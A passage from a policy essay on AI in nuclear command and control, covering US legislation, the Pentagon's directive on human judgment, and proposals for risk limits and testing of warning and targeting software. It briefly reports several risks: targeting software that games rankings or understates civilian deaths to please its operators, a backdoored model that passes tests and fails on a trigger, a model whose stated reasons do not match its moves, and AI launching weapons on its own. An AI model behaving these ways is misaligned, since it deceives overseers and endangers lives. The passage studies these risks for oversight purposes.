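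| US-led political declaration on military AI | "appropriate measures" to ensure responsible use | Military AI in general |

The 2022 joint paper covers the warning chain as well as the order because it uses the word "informing". But it is unclear which actions are critical and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer who watches software classify a launch is arguably involved. Lin doubts that anyone has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning data or recommending targets.

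He imagines a chain with no people in it that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president. The president would still decide, so this would be consistent with the US-China statement. But the president would know only what the software reported about the attack.

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the State Department, calls the US-China statement "low-hanging fruit". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), he argues that leaders were never likely to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp, interviewed by War on the Rocks, call the recent agreements modest progress. Of the five major nuclear powers, only Russia has not committed to keeping that decision under human control. The United States has not withdrawn the political declaration, according to the Irregular Warfare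 Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*. Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify any of these promises.

### American law and the Pentagon's directive

Congress sets much of US defence policy in a yearly National Defense Authorization Act. Section 1638 of the act for fiscal year 2025 sets a policy that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons must require "positive human actions", however the military uses AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* quotes this passage and warns that keeping a human in the loop does not address AI's other problems. The passage does not cover the information a president receives before deciding.

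The act for 2026 comes closer to regulating decision support. Section 1533 sets up a Pentagon team to write a standard method for assessing AI models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* explains that the method includes risk levels based on how the Pentagon uses a model, and a process for approving each use. The act also creates a steering committee on future AI, which must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. LawAI notes that the committee may have met only three or four times by then, and that the act gives it no dedicated staff or budget.

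In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved stricter rules in its draft of the 2027 act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

- prohibit AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon"
- require ways for operators to supervise systems, intervene and take manual control
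- require records of the data and logic behind target selection
- set up a store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Unlike a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. It would also give the main testing job to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The House draft had no rules on human oversight comparable to those in the Senate draft, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. It will bind the Pentagon only once Congress passes it and it becomes law.

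The Pentagon's main rule on human control is Directive 3000.09, last publicly updated in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define them. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. It therefore applies to a missile that selects its own target but not to software that produces a ranked list of targets, even if a commander approves every entry without reviewing it.

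On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The order calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while "maintaining rigorous oversight", but Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the order does not specify who would provide that oversight. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a rushed revision could shorten testing and limit human judgment over the use of force.

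NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the Pentagon's position that responsibility for any AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". This makes clear whom to blame, but it doesn't give that person a way to check the tool. The Patriot crew in Kuwait was responsible for firing at the Tornado but had almost no way to check whether the missile symbol on the screen was correct.

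A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which supplied much of the Senate draft, shows how hard it is to write such a rule. According to the Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026), operators would need a manual override until an AI system became about as reliable as a crewed system. That could remove the override too early, because a machine can match a crew's average reliability and still fail in cases that a crew would handle easily, which is when the override is useful.

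### What the proposals would measure

Several proposals try to turn the general promise of human control into tests that a system can pass or fail. Lin offers principles for policymakers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank, calls for a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear command and control. Saltini and Pan propose a limit on the probability of an accidental launch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cover decision support in general, including conventional targeting.

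| Proposal | What to measure | Who would do it | What would stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | How many of six risk-reducing conditions a use meets | Each country's policymakers | Their own judgment, with no fixed pass mark |
| FAS | False outputs, operators' behaviour under strain, resistance to attack | The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command | Not specified |
| Saltini and Pan | The yearly chance of an accidental launch | Each nuclear state, against an agreed limit | A total above the limit |
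| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Reliability, security and whether the software follows its operators' intent | Pentagon testers, buyers and lawyers | Failing a legal review or purchasing standard |

Lin's five principles are:

1. Humans remain the most important part of nuclear command and control.
2. The risk of using AI depends on the rest of a country's nuclear posture.
3. Countries are very unlikely to reach acceptable international limits on AI in this field, because they could not verify them.
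4. Each country can reduce the risks from its own AI.
5. AI can strengthen human control in some uses.

The second principle matters for early warning. A country without missiles in silos would have less reason to launch before an attack landed, so a false warning from its software would be less dangerous. To illustrate the fifth principle, Lin suggests that AI could flag worrying information about people with access to nuclear weapons, and a human could review it.

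Under the fourth principle, he lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- They can compare it with a clear right answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- An independent safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Predicting when a missile part will need replacing meets most of these conditions. Judging within a minute whether an attack is real fails at least two of them, those on consequences and time for review. Lin says the conditions have no common scale, so policymakers have to weigh them together. This is sensible, but it allows an official who wants a tool to justify it by citing the four conditions it meets and ignoring the other two.

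### A limit on accidental launch

Saltini and Pan propose a numerical safety target for nuclear command and control because having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. They suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark for reactors of less than one large radioactive release per million years of operation, and left designers some freedom in how to meet it.

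Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Step | Safeguards fail separately | Officers rely on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reports an attack that isn't happening | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10 years |
| Backup systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
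| Officers fail to notice | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| Leaders order a launch | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| **Yearly risk of accidental launch** | **1 in 5 million** | **1 in 100,000** |

Even the better system has twice the permitted risk, so its designers would have to improve a safeguard or remove the AI. In the other column, the risk is fifty times higher because officers have come to trust the AI, even though the same number of humans are in the loop.

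The numbers are hard to find. To show with 95% confidence that officers miss no more than 1 false report in 100, a force would need about 300 realistic drills without a miss. Drills can't measure how often a president would order a launch on a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that these methods handle human and organisational failures poorly, and they would also keep layers of backup. Even if the risk proves impossible to estimate, they think the attempt would be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

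Any limit on false launches should come with a limit on missed attacks, because a warning system that never reported an attack would easily meet the first limit.

### Records and review for targeting software

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software. One named person would be accountable for each engagement that used AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and the software would keep readable records of its reasoning. Military lawyers would have to review the software as they review weapons.

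They also want tests for faults that ordinary accuracy scores can miss. Software might learn to rank targets that are easy to confirm above more important ones, or to understate expected civilian deaths because its operators prefer low estimates. An enemy could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular trigger appears.

Careful review of every target would limit the pace of a campaign. But the memo doesn't set a minimum time for review, so a hurried command could count a one-minute check as careful. Readable reasoning is also a limited safeguard, since GPT-5.2's written reasons in Payne's games often failed to predict its moves.

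### Testing an imagined warning tool

The FAS memo gives the fullest account of who would run an assessment. Strategic Command, the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, the research agency DARPA and two Pentagon policy offices would write the framework. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then apply it. They would test software on data similar to what it would process in service, try to attack the software, and watch how operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure.

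Suppose a company offers a tool that reads satellite data and tells a duty officer within 30 seconds whether a suspected launch looks real. The tool's sponsor would first have to show that AI is necessary. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, recommends comparing AI with simpler technology and changes in doctrine before adopting it. If the problem is false alarms caused by sunlight on a sensor, a conventional program that tracks the sun's position might be enough.

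If the tool still looked worthwhile, the testers would set pass marks before seeing any results. The memo has none, so the pass marks and results below are invented.

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tool judges 600 false alarms that fooled a sensor | Confirms no more than 5% | Confirms 24 (4%): pass |
| Tired officers judge similar false alarms | Report fewer as attacks than officers without the tool, who report 6% | Report 3.8%: pass |
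| Tired officers judge simulated real attacks | Miss no more than officers without the tool, who miss 2% | Miss 2%: pass |
| Officers see 200 false alarms that the tool wrongly confirms | Catch at least half of its errors | Catch 60 (30%): fail |
| Testers tamper with a sensor feed 50 times | The tool or the officers notice every time | Notice 50 times: pass |

The 3.8% comes from assuming that officers wrongly report 1% of the false alarms that the tool gets right and 70% of those it gets wrong (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 70%). A reviewer who looked only at this average would approve the tool, because officers make fewer mistakes with it. But in about three-quarters of the remaining mistakes, the officer and the tool agree. Superiors would hear that an officer had confirmed the AI's warning, even though the officer had mostly repeated it.

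The testers therefore refuse this version. The company changes the display so that officers record their own judgment first, then see the tool's output beside the sun's position and the satellite's history of false alarms. In a second test with new cases, officers catch 120 of 200 errors, and their overall rate of false reports falls to about 2.6%. If the other results hold up, the testers could approve the tool for a year's trial alongside the existing system, provided nobody counts it as a second source. Retraining the model would mean repeating the tests.

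It is less clear who could enforce a refusal. Strategic Command would help run the assessment and also use the tool, so it has an interest in the outcome. FAS wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the senior body that approves trade-offs in nuclear programmes, but does not propose giving either of them a veto. Passing the assessment would not prove that the tool was safe in a war. Shanahan warns that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis, and that exercises are essential but insufficient.

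### Secrecy and pressure from rivals

Other countries could not confirm such results. Lin explains that countries can use satellites to count silos and submarines, but not to see what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to examine the running code, and a government could disguise the code's purpose. Saltini and Pan argue that an agreed safety goal suits different countries better than detailed rules, which are hard to verify. But a rival's claim to have met a 1-in-10-million limit would be at least as hard to check, because sharing the calculation would reveal how the rival's warning system could fail.

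The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practices. Reports might reveal differences worth discussing, although they could not rule out a hidden system. Verification matters less for measures to prevent a country's own false alarms, because the United States benefits from not starting a nuclear war by mistake whether or not Russia tests its software.

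A government may still fear that testing will leave it behind a rival with fewer limits. Testing delays a tool's adoption by months, but it doesn't slow the tool down in a crisis, and a rival's faster software doesn't shorten its missiles' flight time. The fear is more reasonable if AI and better sensors enable a rival to find submarines at sea, which Lin suggests could happen. A president who couldn't count on the submarines surviving an attack would have more reason to launch other missiles quickly.

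Ford adds that AI-assisted decisions should be compared with the decisions presidents can make now, not with ideal ones. In an attack, a president might have only minutes to choose from a limited set of prepared plans. AI could help create an alternative that spared some targets, and estimate how many civilians that plan would kill. This could give the president's moral judgment more influence over the outcome. That is a good reason to test such a tool, but not to use it untested, because a wrong casualty estimate could mislead a president who had no time to question it.

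Ford also sees some logic in letting AI fire nuclear weapons on its own to quickly destroy the enemy's remaining weapons once an all-out nuclear war has begun. He acknowledges this would hardly be consistent with the US-China statement. It would also require software that could distinguish an all-out war from a limited one or a false alarm.

### Threats that nobody can call off

All of these proposals assume that governments want to keep human judgment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, describe a reason to remove it. If two countries can destroy each other, a threat to use nuclear weapons first is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Leaders may also hesitate to break the long-standing norm against nuclear use. An automatic system would remove that hesitation, so a threat to let it launch could be more convincing.

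In a survey experiment, British members of parliament and the general public considered a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and they were more willing to back down.

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, was a defensive precedent. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could instead use automation to protect a conquest. Their survey experiment suggests that such a threat could influence people, but it can't show what a government would do in a real crisis, when NATO would have its own intelligence and allies to consult.

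A real government would also have to prove that it had given up control. Lin's point that limits on AI are hard to verify applies here, because outsiders could not easily tell whether a leader had kept a secret way to cancel the launch. If they suspected one, the threat would lose much of its added force. A leader with no way to cancel would be exposed to every error in the system's sensors, including a false report that NATO troops had crossed the line.
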